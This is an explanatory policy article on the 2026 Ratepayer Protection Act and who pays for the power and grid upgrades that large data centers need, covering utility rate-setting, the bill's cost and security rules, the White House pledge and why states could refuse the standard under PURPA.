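# The Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 and who pays for data center electricity

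## How electricity bills are set and why data centers became a dispute

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340 in the House, S. 5028 in the Senate) is a bipartisan US bill meant to make large data centers pay for the power plants and lines that utilities build to serve them, so that other electricity customers, or ratepayers, don't have to. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2026, and the House passed it 417-3 on September 16 (ABC News, *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers*, 2026). Two weeks later it stalled in the Senate, where a motion to take it up got 57 of the 60 votes it needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). On December 3, President Trump signed a different, broader law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up energy projects and requires new AI data centers to cover the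 electricity costs they add (Associated Press, *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays*, 2026).

### What a household pays for

Most of a household's electricity bill pays for generation, transmission and distribution. Generation covers the power itself and the plants kept ready to produce it. Transmission carries power over long distances on a high-voltage network, and distribution delivers it to the customer's meter through local substations, poles and low-voltage wires. The bill also includes taxes and charges for state programs. Some utilities list these parts separately, while others combine them into one price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.

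Data centers affect these parts unequally. The Regulatory Assistance Project (RAP), a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, points out that every significant data center connects to the grid at the transmission level, so it rarely changes what a utility spends on neighborhood wires. If a household ends up paying for a data center, it will mostly pay through generation and transmission, which make up the bulk of the residential rate in most places.

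### How a utility's revenue is built up

Most Americans get their electricity over the wires of a for-profit company that holds a state-granted monopoly in its territory. Since customers cannot take their business to another set of wires, a state utility commission has to approve what the company charges. It does so in a rate case, a proceeding that resembles a trial, under a legal standard that rates be "just and reasonable." The utility opens the case by filing its accounts and asking for a total sum of money, its revenue requirement:

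*revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (rate base × allowed return)*

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs, which the utility recovers without a profit. The rate base is the part of the utility's investment in plants, lines and other equipment that customers have not yet paid off. Depreciation is the part of that investment they pay back each year. The allowed return is the percentage that the commission lets the utility earn on the rate base for its lenders and shareholders.

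A hypothetical utility has $600 million in operating costs, $200 million in depreciation and a $5 billion rate base on which it may earn 8%, or $400 million. Its revenue requirement is the sum of operating costs, depreciation and this return, which is $1.2 billion. If the utility sells 10 billion kWh a year, its average price is 12 cents per kWh.

The profit in this formula comes from the rate base, so a utility has to build more to earn more. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard Law School paper, notes that lawmakers and regulators intended the formula to push utilities to expand as demand for power grew. A data center that needs a new plant and a new substation gives the utility an opportunity to enlarge its rate base. Regulators do not approve every increase in full, however. *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise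 higher* (Martucci, 2026) cites a finding by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, that over the past five years they approved 64% of the dollar value of the revenue increases that utilities requested.

### Who pays which share

Once the commission has set the total, it decides how much each group of customers pays. The utility proposes a split among rate classes, which are groups of customers billed under the same rules, usually residential, commercial and industrial. Under the principle of cost causation, each class should pay roughly what it costs to serve. Households pay the highest price per kWh because they need the whole distribution network and each uses little electricity. A factory takes power at high voltage, needs less local equipment and spreads its fixed costs over far more energy.

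The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, publishes average electricity prices each month. Its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) puts the August 2026 average at 18.16 cents per kWh for residential customers, 14.47 cents for commercial customers and 9.64 cents for industrial customers.

Cost causation is an inexact standard because a transmission line serves all customers at once, and accountants can defend several ways of splitting its cost. Industrial customers hire experts whose studies find that industrial rates should fall, and consumer advocates present their own studies. Any cost that one class of customers avoids is charged to another. Commissioners also have political reasons to favor one class over another. Martin and Peskoe observe that an elected commissioner may want to please households, who vote, while one appointed by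 a governor may want to please large employers. All parties rely on records that the utility keeps. Federal auditors found that the utility company FirstEnergy had recorded lobbying expenses tied to political corruption as legitimate costs and included them in rates, which no one had caught in a rate case.

Large customers can lower their share in ways that households can't. Some negotiate individual, often confidential, contracts with the utility instead of paying the standard rate for their class. Many also pay a demand charge based on how much power they draw when demand on the whole system peaks for the year. A data center that predicts this peak and draws less from the grid during it can cut its bill considerably. The lower peak may reduce power prices for everyone, but the utility still has to recover the cost of its lines, so other customers pay part of the data center's share.

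Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings on data center rates and were skeptical of utilities' assurances that their deals keep data center costs off other customers' bills. They write that checking such an assurance is "all but impossible." That difficulty counts against the utilities, which ask commissions to take the claim on trust, and against anyone who offers a precise figure for the subsidy.

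### The division between states and FERC

A state commission controls only part of a customer's electricity bill. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, states regulate local wires and retail sales, which are sales to final customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which one company sells power to another for resale. (Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.) A state commission generally has to let a utility pass on charges that FERC has approved, even if the state would have set them differently.

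How much this matters depends on the state. In some states, the utility still owns its power plants, so generation costs go through the formula above and the state commission reviews nearly all of them. In restructured states, the utility owns only the wires and buys power for its customers in a wholesale market that FERC supervises. Wholesale electricity prices closely follow natural gas prices in all but the center of the country, according to EIA.

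In June 2025, higher wholesale costs raised the supply part of household electricity rates around Chicago by about 3 cents, to roughly 10 cents per kWh. RAP estimates that this adds $100 to $200 a year to most residential customers' bills. ComEd, the local utility, attributed the increase mainly to a capacity market, an auction in which the regional grid operator, PJM Interconnection, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM runs the grid from northern Illinois to New Jersey. RAP attributes part of the jump in auction prices to data centers and part to older problems, such as slow permitting and long waits to connect new plants.

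Transmission rates have a similar gap. FERC approves the rates for a high-voltage line, a regional operator may split the cost among several utilities, and each state commission then divides its own utility's share among the rate classes. Each step follows its own formula, and none has to account for which customer made the line necessary. Martin and Peskoe list this gap between federal and state methods as one of the ways data center costs get into other people's bills.

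Any federal measure on the subject must therefore specify which regulators it acts through. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have directed states to consider a standard for retail rates. BAAJA would instead direct federal regulators to require large data centers to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

### Average cost and incremental cost

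Nearly all customers pay average-cost prices. The utility pools the cost of old and new equipment, and a formula spreads the total over everyone in a customer class. The alternative is to charge a customer its incremental cost, which is the extra cost the utility incurs to serve that customer.

Suppose the invented utility gains a data center that will use 1 billion kWh a year, and that serving it takes $900 million worth of new plants and lines with a life of 30 years. In the first year, that adds $30 million in depreciation, $72 million in return and, say, $48 million in fuel and other operating costs, for a total of $150 million. The revenue requirement rises to $1.35 billion, and sales rise to 11 billion kWh.

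| | Before | Average-cost pricing | Incremental pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to existing customers | 12.0 cents | 12.3 cents | 12.0 cents |
| Price to the data center | – | 12.3 cents | 15.0 cents |
| Paid by existing customers | $1,200 million | $1,227 million | $1,200 million |
| Paid by the data center | – | $123 million | $150 million |

Under average-cost pricing, other customers pay $27 million a year of the data center's cost. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay about $2.45 more each month. Other customers would pay even more if the data center paid a low industrial rate instead of the average rate.

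The result reverses when new supply is cheap. If the same data center had added only $90 million a year to costs, the average price would have fallen to 11.7 cents, and every existing customer would have gained because the data center would be helping to pay for existing equipment. Under average-cost pricing, a new data center raises other customers' rates if it costs more to serve than it pays, and lowers them if it costs less. For much of the twentieth century, larger plants made cheaper power, so sharing the cost of growth benefited nearly everyone.

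Incremental pricing also has problems. A new line may serve the data center today and a housing development in five years, so someone has to judge how much of its cost the data center caused. It also raises a question of fairness, because a family that moves to town adds to costs too, and nobody proposes to bill the family for a share of a power plant. The argument for treating data centers differently is that one identifiable customer can be large enough to make a new plant necessary by itself.

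Even the right price doesn't help if the customer stops paying it. If the data center in the example closed after a year, the fuel cost would disappear, but about $100 million a year in depreciation and return would remain. Spread over the other customers, that would come to 1 cent per kWh, almost four times the cost shifted to them under average-cost pricing. Utility regulators call the unpaid cost of such equipment a stranded cost.

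### How large the new demand is

The Act's standard would apply to new data center sites with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. Running around the clock, a 100-megawatt load uses 72 million kWh in a 30-day month. The May edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that the average household in the Pacific states would use about 660 kWh a month over the summer, so the load would match about 109,000 such households. Data centers do not run at their peak every hour, and households in hotter regions use more, so the equivalent number of households is usually lower. Many projects are much larger than 100 megawatts. Martin and Peskoe date the first plans for facilities of several hundred megawatts, as much as the city of Cleveland uses, to 2023. By the end of 2024, companies had started on campuses of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

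The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, provides the best official national estimate. It estimates that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. On those numbers, data centers would account for a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030.

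Smith and colleagues base their figures on shipments of servers and chips and the power each device draws. This makes the figures more reliable than utilities' forecasts, which partly count requests for service. Those forecasts can be too high because a developer in a hurry may ask several utilities for power but build in only one place, and because utilities have an incentive to show investors a large number. Oncor, a Texas utility, has announced 82 gigawatts of potential data center demand, about as much as the entire Texas market drew at its peak in 2024. But the laboratory's method doesn't account for changes in whether the grid can supply the power. EIA noted in its September 2026 outlook that Texas had stopped connecting new data centers while it audited the proposed projects.

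Household prices rose over the same period. The average residential price was 16.5 cents per kWh in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025. In November 2026, EIA expected it to average 18.2 cents for 2026, about 10% more than in 2024, and 18.7 cents for 2027. In August 2026, the latest month available, the price was 3.4% higher than a year earlier, and hot weather raised residential consumption by 7.9%. Together, these increases imply that households spent nearly 12% more on electricity than in August 2025. Price changes varied widely by state. Across all types of customer, the average price rose 17.3% in Georgia and fell 18.2% in Connecticut between August 2025 and August 2026.

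None of these figures shows that data centers caused the increase, but many people believed there was a connection. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) found that Google searches about electricity prices in March 2026 were about eight times their historical average, and that more than one in ten also mentioned AI. In a poll that ABC News cited in September, nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about how data centers would affect energy prices. Supporters of the projects pointed to jobs, investment and tax revenue. Residents near proposed sites also objected to noise and water use.

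On March 4, 2026, seven technology companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, guaranteeing that their data centers' energy needs would not raise household electricity costs. RAP judged that the companies would struggle to keep the pledge, which did not change state or federal law. The Ratepayer Protection Act, introduced three months later, would have made parts of the pledge law.

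## What the Ratepayer Protection Act would require of data centers

The core of the Act is a single standard for electricity rates, a little over 200 words long. The Act would add it to the federal standards in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which state commissions must consider but may refuse to adopt. The Act would therefore place no direct federal obligation on any data center. In a state that adopted the standard, the commission would apply it to utilities, which would apply it to data centers through their rates and contracts.

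Drafters revised the standard twice between April and July 2026. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), contains a rule on costs, a rule on financial security and a definition of the customers both rules cover.

### The cost rule

A utility's rate for a large-load customer would have to recover "the full, incremental cost of any generation, transmission, or distribution upgrade" needed to serve that customer. This would replace average-cost pricing for the new equipment. The rule would also apply to negotiated contracts, because PURPA's definition of a rate includes contracts for the sale of electricity. A utility could still keep the terms confidential, but it could no longer agree to a price too low to cover the upgrades.

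The rule mentions only upgrades, so utilities could dispute whether data centers must also cover fuel and other operating costs. In the earlier hypothetical, a utility spends $900 million on plants and lines for a new data center. Its costs rise by $150 million a year, with $102 million for depreciation and return on the new equipment and $48 million for fuel and other operating costs. At the average price, the data center pays $123 million. The utility could claim that this already covers the $102 million, even though other customers still pay $27 million of the total. To prevent this, a commission would have to apply the data center's payments to its fuel and operating costs first. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, Representative Kathy Castor (2026), a Florida Democrat and one of the bill's two original House sponsors, clearly had the full $150 million in mind when she told colleagues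 that a data center "should pay for the power and upgrades that it needs."

The rule also sets only a minimum charge. If new supply is cheap and the data center adds only $90 million a year to costs, average-cost pricing would charge it $117 million and save existing customers $27 million. A rate that brought in exactly $90 million would meet the standard but save them nothing. A commission could set a higher rate, but the standard would not require it to.

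### A data center cancelled halfway through construction

The developer might cancel the project after the utility has spent half of the $900 million. Utilities normally bill for the energy a customer uses and the peak power it draws, so a data center that never opens would pay nothing. If the commission let the utility recover the $450 million from other customers on the usual terms, they would pay $15 million in depreciation and $36 million in return in the first year. That is about half a cent per kWh, or $4.59 a month for a household that uses 900 kWh. The amount would be lower if the utility found another use for the equipment, or if the commission denied it a return on the abandoned project.

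To keep such costs with the developer, the cost rule also covers a customer "terminating a contract or other agreement" for electricity or "otherwise ceasing the purchase of electric energy." In practice, the utility would probably write an exit fee or a minimum monthly payment into the contract. The same clause would apply if the data center opened and then closed a year later. A data center that stayed open but used a third of the power it had planned on would be a harder case, since it would have neither ended its contract nor stopped buying. The general duty to recover the full cost would still apply, but a price per kWh would recover far less than that unless the contract also set a minimum payment.

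A claim against the developer is worth little if the developer has no money. Companies often set up a separate business for each project, whose main asset may be a half-finished building. To address this risk, the Act's security rule would make the utility require "financial assurances or contributions to cover the cost of such upgrade" before it makes the upgrade. An assurance could be a deposit, a parent company's guarantee or a letter of credit, under which a bank pays if the customer does not. In the example, the utility would hold $900 million in security before it started building and draw on $450 million of it after the cancellation. The Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak describes the purpose as reducing the risk that demand changes after a utility has invested, in its statement *Fedorchak applauds committee passage bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026).

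With a contribution, the customer pays for the equipment, usually while the utility is building it. This protects other customers best, because the utility has no investment to recover from them. The standard allows either contributions or assurances, but the utility has a reason to prefer assurances because it earns no return on equipment the customer paid for.

The Ratepayer Protection Act does not specify how long the security must last. A utility could release it the day the data center opens, when the utility still has 30 years of equipment costs to recover. From then on, other customers' protection would depend on the exit clause and the company's ability to pay.

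### Which customers the standard covers

A large-load customer is a non-residential consumer that requests or signs an agreement to buy electricity for computing facilities with a combined peak demand of at least 100 megawatts "at a single site or campus." Counting the facilities together is meant to stop a developer from avoiding the standard by dividing a 300-megawatt campus into four 75-megawatt buildings. It is less certain that the standard would apply if a different company signs for each building, as can happen on a campus with several tenants.

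The standard would not cover a 95-megawatt data center. It also would not cover two 90-megawatt data centers in different towns, even if one company owned both and together they required a new power plant. By contrast, BAAJA's data center rules start at 20 megawatts.

The Act also leaves "peak electric demand" open to interpretation. It could mean the amount in the contract, the highest reading on the meter, or everything the site uses, including power from its own generators. Many data centers grow in stages, so one that opens at 60 megawatts with plans to reach 200 within five years might or might not count as a large-load customer on its first day.

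Only requests and agreements made on or after the date of enactment would count. This would spare commissions disputes over signed contracts that lenders and investors had relied on. Existing data centers would keep their terms unless they signed new agreements. A developer with a request pending at enactment would become subject to the standard when it signed an agreement. The cutoff would give developers a reason to sign before the bill became law. Because the definition includes customers that have only made a request, a utility could not avoid the security rule by building first and signing the contract later.

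### When an upgrade is "necessary"

Both rules depend on whether an upgrade is "necessary to serve the load" of a particular customer, a phrase the bill does not define. The answer is obvious for a substation at the data center's gate but much less so for equipment farther away.

The phrase "full, incremental cost" has three defensible readings when a utility builds a line early because of a data center. If the utility builds a $300 million line in 2028 instead of 2032, the data center's lawyers could say that it owes nothing, because the utility would have built the line anyway. A consumer advocate could reply that the data center should pay the full $300 million, because nobody else needed the line in 2028. An economist might charge the data center only for the cost of building four years early, which comes to about $80 million at an 8% return.

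Who pays also depends on the order in which customers arrive. If a substation has 100 megawatts to spare, a data center that takes all of it needs no upgrade there and owes nothing extra under the standard. If a growing suburb needs 40 megawatts the next year, the utility has to enlarge the substation. No household in the suburb is a large-load customer, so the cost goes into everyone's rates, even though the data center took the spare capacity.

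The costs of high-voltage lines are even harder to assign, because power flows over the whole network and a new line may relieve congestion for several cities. The standard covers transmission upgrades but provides no method for dividing the cost of a shared line between a data center and everyone else. Where a regional operator has already split a line's cost among utilities, the state commission would have to determine how much of its own utility's share is due to the data center.

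Commissions would have to settle these questions case by case, relying mostly on the utility's own engineering studies. Martin and Peskoe's warning that a utility's claims are hard to check would apply here too. Leaving the wording general is defensible, since state electricity systems differ and a detailed federal formula would fit some of them badly. But two states could adopt the same wording and charge similar data centers very different amounts. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) suggested that the national association of state commissions or an independent body write a model tariff to guide how costs are allocated.

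### How the definition changed between April and July

A discussion draft of the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), dated April 22, already had the two rules in almost their final wording. A U.S. House subcommittee took up the draft on April 29 along with six other bills, and Castor and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the bill on June 18. Most of the changes between the draft and the bill were to the definition of a large-load customer.

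| Version | Customer | Type of agreement | Size and site | Use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 22 draft | Non-residential retail electric customer | Contract | 100 megawatts at one site or campus, behind a single point of interconnection | Any |
| June 18 bill | Non-residential electric consumer | Contract or other agreement | 100 megawatts at one site or campus | Any |
| July substitute | Non-residential electric consumer | Contract or other agreement | 100 megawatts at one site or campus | Primarily data storage and computing |
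| S. 5028 | Non-residential electric consumer | Contract or other agreement | 100 megawatts at one site or campus | Primarily data storage and computing |

The June changes closed possible loopholes. Under the April draft, a developer might have escaped the standard by building a second point of interconnection, the place where a customer's equipment joins the grid. The added words "or other agreement" cover deals that fall short of a full contract, which matters when developers cancel projects early.

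The July change, by contrast, narrowed the bill. Until then, a steel mill or chemical plant that signed up for 100 megawatts would have had to meet the same terms as a data center. The American Iron and Steel Institute (AISI) had objected that this would create cost and regulatory uncertainty for existing and future steelmaking. The substitute limited the standard to facilities that need electricity "primarily to operate information technology infrastructure and related systems" for data storage and computing. That wording seems broad enough to include cryptocurrency mines, but it would exclude a car factory with its own server room.

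The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the narrowed bill 52-0 on July 21. The steel institute and Industrial Energy Consumers of America, which represents manufacturers, endorsed the change, Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, had supported the earlier version but objected to the narrowed one. Its president, Josh Levi, argued that the bill singled out one industry and left the public exposed to the costs of growth in other industries. Microsoft and Google had also endorsed the earlier version, and neither had publicly changed its position by the day after the vote.

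Levi had a point about the principle. A $200 million line costs other customers the same whether it serves a factory or a data center. Based on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures, customers other than data centers will account for about two-thirds of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. But an unknown part of that two-thirds comes from homes and small businesses, which neither version would have covered. Committee members had reasons besides cost to exempt manufacturers. The steel institute tied the exemption to investment and jobs, and few people were protesting against steel mills.

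Some official descriptions did not reflect the change. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's press release from the day of the vote, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026), still defined a large-load customer as any non-residential consumer above the threshold.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had introduced S. 5028, the U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), on July 16. It already contained the computing limit, which House staff had put in their draft by June 30. The Senate bill puts the definition first and splits the exit clause into two numbered items, but its obligations, threshold and exemption for states that have already acted are the same as in the July substitute.

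### The White House pledge and the bill

The cost rule has a precedent in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 4, 2026, originally signed by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said of the pledge, "we want to put [it] into statute," according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Argus Media reported that the bill "largely mirrors" the pledge. The bill does mirror the promises about paying for equipment, but the pledge contains several others. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* lists five commitments, which compare with the bill as follows.

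| Pledge | Ratepayer Protection Act |
|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost | Pay the full cost of necessary generation upgrades, with no duty to bring new supply |
| Pay for all new delivery equipment the data centers require | Pay for necessary transmission and distribution upgrades |
| Negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not the company uses the power | Pay rates that recover the cost of upgrades even if the customer leaves |
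| Hire locally and invest in job training | No equivalent |
| Work with grid operators and, where possible, offer backup generators during shortages | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Provide security or contributions before construction |

The pledge's first commitment goes further than the bill because a company that brings its own power plant adds to supply. A company that only pays for upgrades may still compete with households for scarce power until the new plants open. The pledge also has no 100-megawatt threshold. But its third commitment covers power and infrastructure "brought online" for the company. Read literally, that excludes a half-built plant whose customer has cancelled, the case the bill's security rule handles best.

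The White House later expanded the pledge to more than 300 organizations, including utilities, electric cooperatives, data center developers and state governors. The White House says the participants deliver roughly 80% of the power that reaches American homes and businesses, and that the pledge protects 263 million people. Those figures measure how many customers the participants serve, not whether any of them has paid less or any utility has changed a rate.

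Critics have concentrated on enforcement. *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a blog post from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, notes that the commitments are voluntary. It quotes Ari Peskoe, the Harvard lawyer who co-wrote the study of utility proceedings, who says the pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because neither the White House nor the technology companies control retail rates. The White House has answered similar doubts by saying that regulators, buyers and sellers of electricity have now all made commitments. But it counts governors as the regulators, and commissions rather than governors decide rate cases. The published commitments also include no penalty for a company that breaks them.

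Klaus and MacCarthy are more favorable. They argue that separate rates and payment for unused power address the two main risks to other customers, shared construction costs and stranded investment. They also think the public promises make it easier for politicians to impose binding rules, since companies can hardly oppose terms they have already accepted. Even so, they concluded in July that congressional interest would not settle the matter, because states hold the authority to regulate electric utilities. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, and states that donations do not influence its authors' findings.

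## Why states could refuse the standard

The Act would have added its standard to the list in section 111(d) of PURPA, whose standards states may refuse. The standard's cost rule and security rule both use "shall," but *Retail rates, distributed generation, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005*, an article about an earlier group of standards on the same list, explains that "shall" there means only "shall consider."

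Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House energy subcommittee, said in June that the bill would create "a baseline standard" to protect Americans from large rate increases, Quartz reported. A baseline is normally a minimum, but any state could have gone below this one.

### How the duty to consider works

The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* applies PURPA's rate standards to any utility that has sold more than 500 million kWh in a year to final customers. That is about what 46,000 households use at 900 kWh a month each, so many small utilities fall outside the law. A single 100-megawatt data center running around the clock would use about 876 million kWh a year, enough to put any small utility over the threshold. But sales count only after a delay, so a rural utility that first passed 500 million kWh in 2027 would not come under PURPA until 2029. By then, it would have signed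 its contract with the data center and built most of the equipment.

A state commission has to consider the standard for each utility whose rates it sets. Many city-owned and cooperative utilities set their own rates, so they have to consider the standard themselves. A cooperative's board could have ended up deciding whether to impose stricter terms on a data center it had recruited.

The commission has to give public notice, hold a hearing and issue a written determination based on the evidence. It decides whether the standard would serve PURPA's purposes, which are energy conservation, efficient use of utilities' equipment and equitable rates, and then whether to put the standard into effect. It can decline a standard that it finds would serve those purposes, as long as it publishes its reasons. It can also write a different rule, such as one that starts at 50 megawatts or covers factories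 too. It may put the standard into effect only as far as state law allows, so a commission that wanted to charge data centers the full cost of upgrades would still have needed the authority under state law.

Customers have stronger rights to participate in the hearing than to determine its outcome. The *Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978*, as amended through 2021, lets the Secretary of Energy, the utility and any of its customers take part. Participants can obtain relevant information from the other parties, which would help them check a utility's claims. A customer who contributes substantially to a position that the commission approves can recover legal and expert fees from the utility, unless the state has another way to pay for consumer representation. A data center that already buys power from the utility has the same right to take part, and usually has a much larger budget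 for experts.

Anyone can sue in state court to make a commission hold the hearing and reach a decision, and participants can ask a state court to review that decision. PURPA keeps nearly all such suits out of federal court. Because the law permits refusal, a court could order a commission to decide, but not to adopt the standard simply because it is on the federal list.

The U.S. House text gave commissions one year from enactment to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. If the president had signed the bill on October 1, 2026, a commission would have had to begin or set a hearing date by October 1, 2027, and decide by October 1, 2028.

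PURPA has no penalty for missing such deadlines. A late commission would have had to consider the standard in the first rate case that began more than three years after enactment, which in this example means after October 1, 2029. If the utility's next rate case began in 2032, the commission could have waited until then. A consumer group could have requested a determination in an earlier rate case, and PURPA would have required the commission to grant that request. None of these rules would have forced a reluctant state to charge data centers more, which is why Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected that the bill lacked force.

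### The exemption for states that had already acted

Many commissions might not have faced a deadline at all. The House text lifted both the deadlines and the later rate-case requirement for any utility if, before enactment, one of the following had happened:

- The state had put the standard, or a comparable one, into effect for that utility.
- The commission, or a utility that sets its own rates, had held a proceeding to consider such a standard.
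- The state legislature had voted on such a standard for that utility.

A state would have qualified for the exemption if its commission had held a proceeding and rejected every proposal, or if its legislature had voted a bill down. The exemption depended on whether a state had considered the question, so a state could qualify without giving households any protection.

The House text also did not define "comparable." For example, a state might have approved a tariff that made large customers pay for a minimum amount of power but kept average-cost pricing. A utility could call that tariff comparable to the federal standard because both protect against stranded costs. A consumer advocate could answer that the tariff did not address the price of new supply, which the cost rule covers.

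Congress has set tighter limits on some earlier exemptions. For a 2005 standard on time-based electricity prices, a proceeding or legislative vote counted only if it took place within the previous three years. A 2021 standard on electric vehicle charging put the same limit on legislative votes. The Ratepayer Protection Act had no age limit, so a commission could have relied on a proceeding from before the current growth in data centers if that proceeding had considered a comparable standard.

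There is a reasonable argument for some exemption, since a commission that has just spent a year on large-load rates would learn little by repeating the work. Read literally, the exemption also did not cancel a customer's right to request consideration during a rate case. But the commission could then have relied on its earlier decision and the evidence behind it, so the request might have achieved little.

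The number of states that would have qualified for an exemption is uncertain. State legislatures had considered more than 150 energy bills in 2026 by June, and at least 11 states had seen bills for a moratorium on new data centers, according to Quartz. These figures can't settle the number because many of the energy bills may have had nothing to do with data center rates, a bill can die without a vote, and voting on a moratorium is different from voting on who pays for equipment such as substations.

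The data center rate proceedings that Martin and Peskoe reviewed are more relevant. But some dealt with a single company's contract, and a commission that approved one contract may not have considered a general standard. Several states had also approved large-load tariffs by then. Together, the proceedings and tariffs suggest that the exemption would have covered utilities in many of the states where data centers were growing fastest, but they do not support a precise count. Counting whole states could also mislead, because the exemption might have applied to one utility in a state and not to another.

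The hearing requirement would have mattered most in places that had not yet dealt with a very large data center. A rule can do the most good there because a commission can adopt it before the utility signs its first contract, but a commission there might also see the least reason to hurry.

### Why Congress did not order states to adopt it

Congress considered binding rate standards when it wrote PURPA. The Carter administration proposed minimum federal standards and the House passed them, according to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). The Senate energy committee rejected them as "an unnecessary intrusion" into an area that states had traditionally regulated. It argued that state regulators had the expertise to study costs, that rates had to suit each utility's territory, and that delays in federal regulation could hurt utilities'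 finances. The final law kept a federal list of standards but let states decide whether to adopt them.

This compromise makes a bill easier to pass, because lawmakers can endorse a policy without forcing it on a state that objects. Congress used it again in 2005 for net metering, which credits customers for surplus power from their solar panels. According to Dotson (2020), a filing that defended states' freedom to design their own programs, Congress first tried to write the details of a national policy. It then required states and self-regulating utilities only to decide whether to adopt one, and won over groups that had opposed the earlier bills. The same freedom to refuse may help explain the House's nearly unanimous vote for the Ratepayer Protection Act.

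The Constitution also limits what Congress can order state governments to do. Mississippi and its utility commission sued over PURPA in April 1979. They argued that the law exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. A federal district court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1982.

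Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five justices, reasoned that electricity is plainly part of interstate commerce, so Congress could have taken over the regulation of retail sales. It could therefore also let states keep regulating on the condition that they consider federal proposals. A state that objected could stop regulating utilities. Blackmun acknowledged that this choice was difficult and that few states were likely to give up regulation, but he did not think that made the condition unconstitutional. He also stressed that PURPA let the states decide whether to adopt the proposals.

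Justice Lewis Powell accepted the duty to consider but not the federal rules on how commissions had to conduct their hearings. Six justices therefore supported the duty, and five supported the procedures.

O'Connor and two other justices would have struck down both. She wrote that PURPA conscripted state commissions "into the national bureaucratic army." She argued that the power to govern includes the power to decide which ideas deserve attention, and that a commission busy with Congress's proposals has less time for local ones. She called the choice to stop regulating utilities an "absurdity." She also thought a direct federal takeover would be less intrusive, because states would be free to work on other problems and voters would know whom to hold responsible. Blackmun replied that her idea of state sovereignty was "almost mystical."

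O'Connor's point about responsibility applies well to the Ratepayer Protection Act. Members of Congress could have told voters that they had acted on electricity costs, while state commissioners took the blame for whatever rates followed. Her objection to the extra work is weaker here, because the Act would have added one standard on a subject many commissions were already considering, and it exempted those that had held a proceeding.

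The Court later moved toward O'Connor's general view. In *New York v. United States* (1992), she wrote for a majority that Congress may not compel states to enact or administer a federal regulatory program, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Court applied the principle to orders directed at state and local officers. Both decisions left *FERC v. Mississippi* in place because PURPA only required states to consider the federal standards. Ordering every state commission to adopt the Act's cost rule would probably have been unconstitutional.

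Congress had other ways to make the rule binding. It could have regulated data centers and utilities directly and had FERC enforce the rules, though FERC would then have had to take over retail rate work from the states. O'Connor pointed to a 1977 surface mining law that lets a state run its own federally approved program and has the federal government run one if the state declines. PURPA also contains a stronger provision than the duty to consider. Section 210, which promotes small independent power producers, directs FERC to write rules and the states to carry them out, and FERC can sue a state that does not. The Court upheld this too, in part because states could comply by settling disputes between those producers and utilities.

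A narrower option was to use FERC's existing powers, such as by attaching cost rules to a data center's connection to the high-voltage grid. BAAJA also works through federal regulators, so it does not depend on each state's consent in the same way.

### What earlier standards achieved

The duty to consider had its best result in PURPA's first years. The 1978 law listed six rate standards, including lower prices at off-peak hours and an end to discounts for using more power. Dotson and Bovarnick (2015), in *A Forward-Looking Agenda for the Nation's Public Utility Commissions*, reported that at least 32 states adopted each standard within three years. They concluded that simply requiring commissions to examine policies in a formal proceeding had led states to adopt good ones. They wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and wanted Congress to add new standards on clean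 energy and resilience.

The figure does not show how many of those states acted because of PURPA. The Senate committee observed in 1977 that many commissions were already experimenting with new kinds of rates. High fuel prices also gave commissions a reason to encourage conservation, apart from PURPA.

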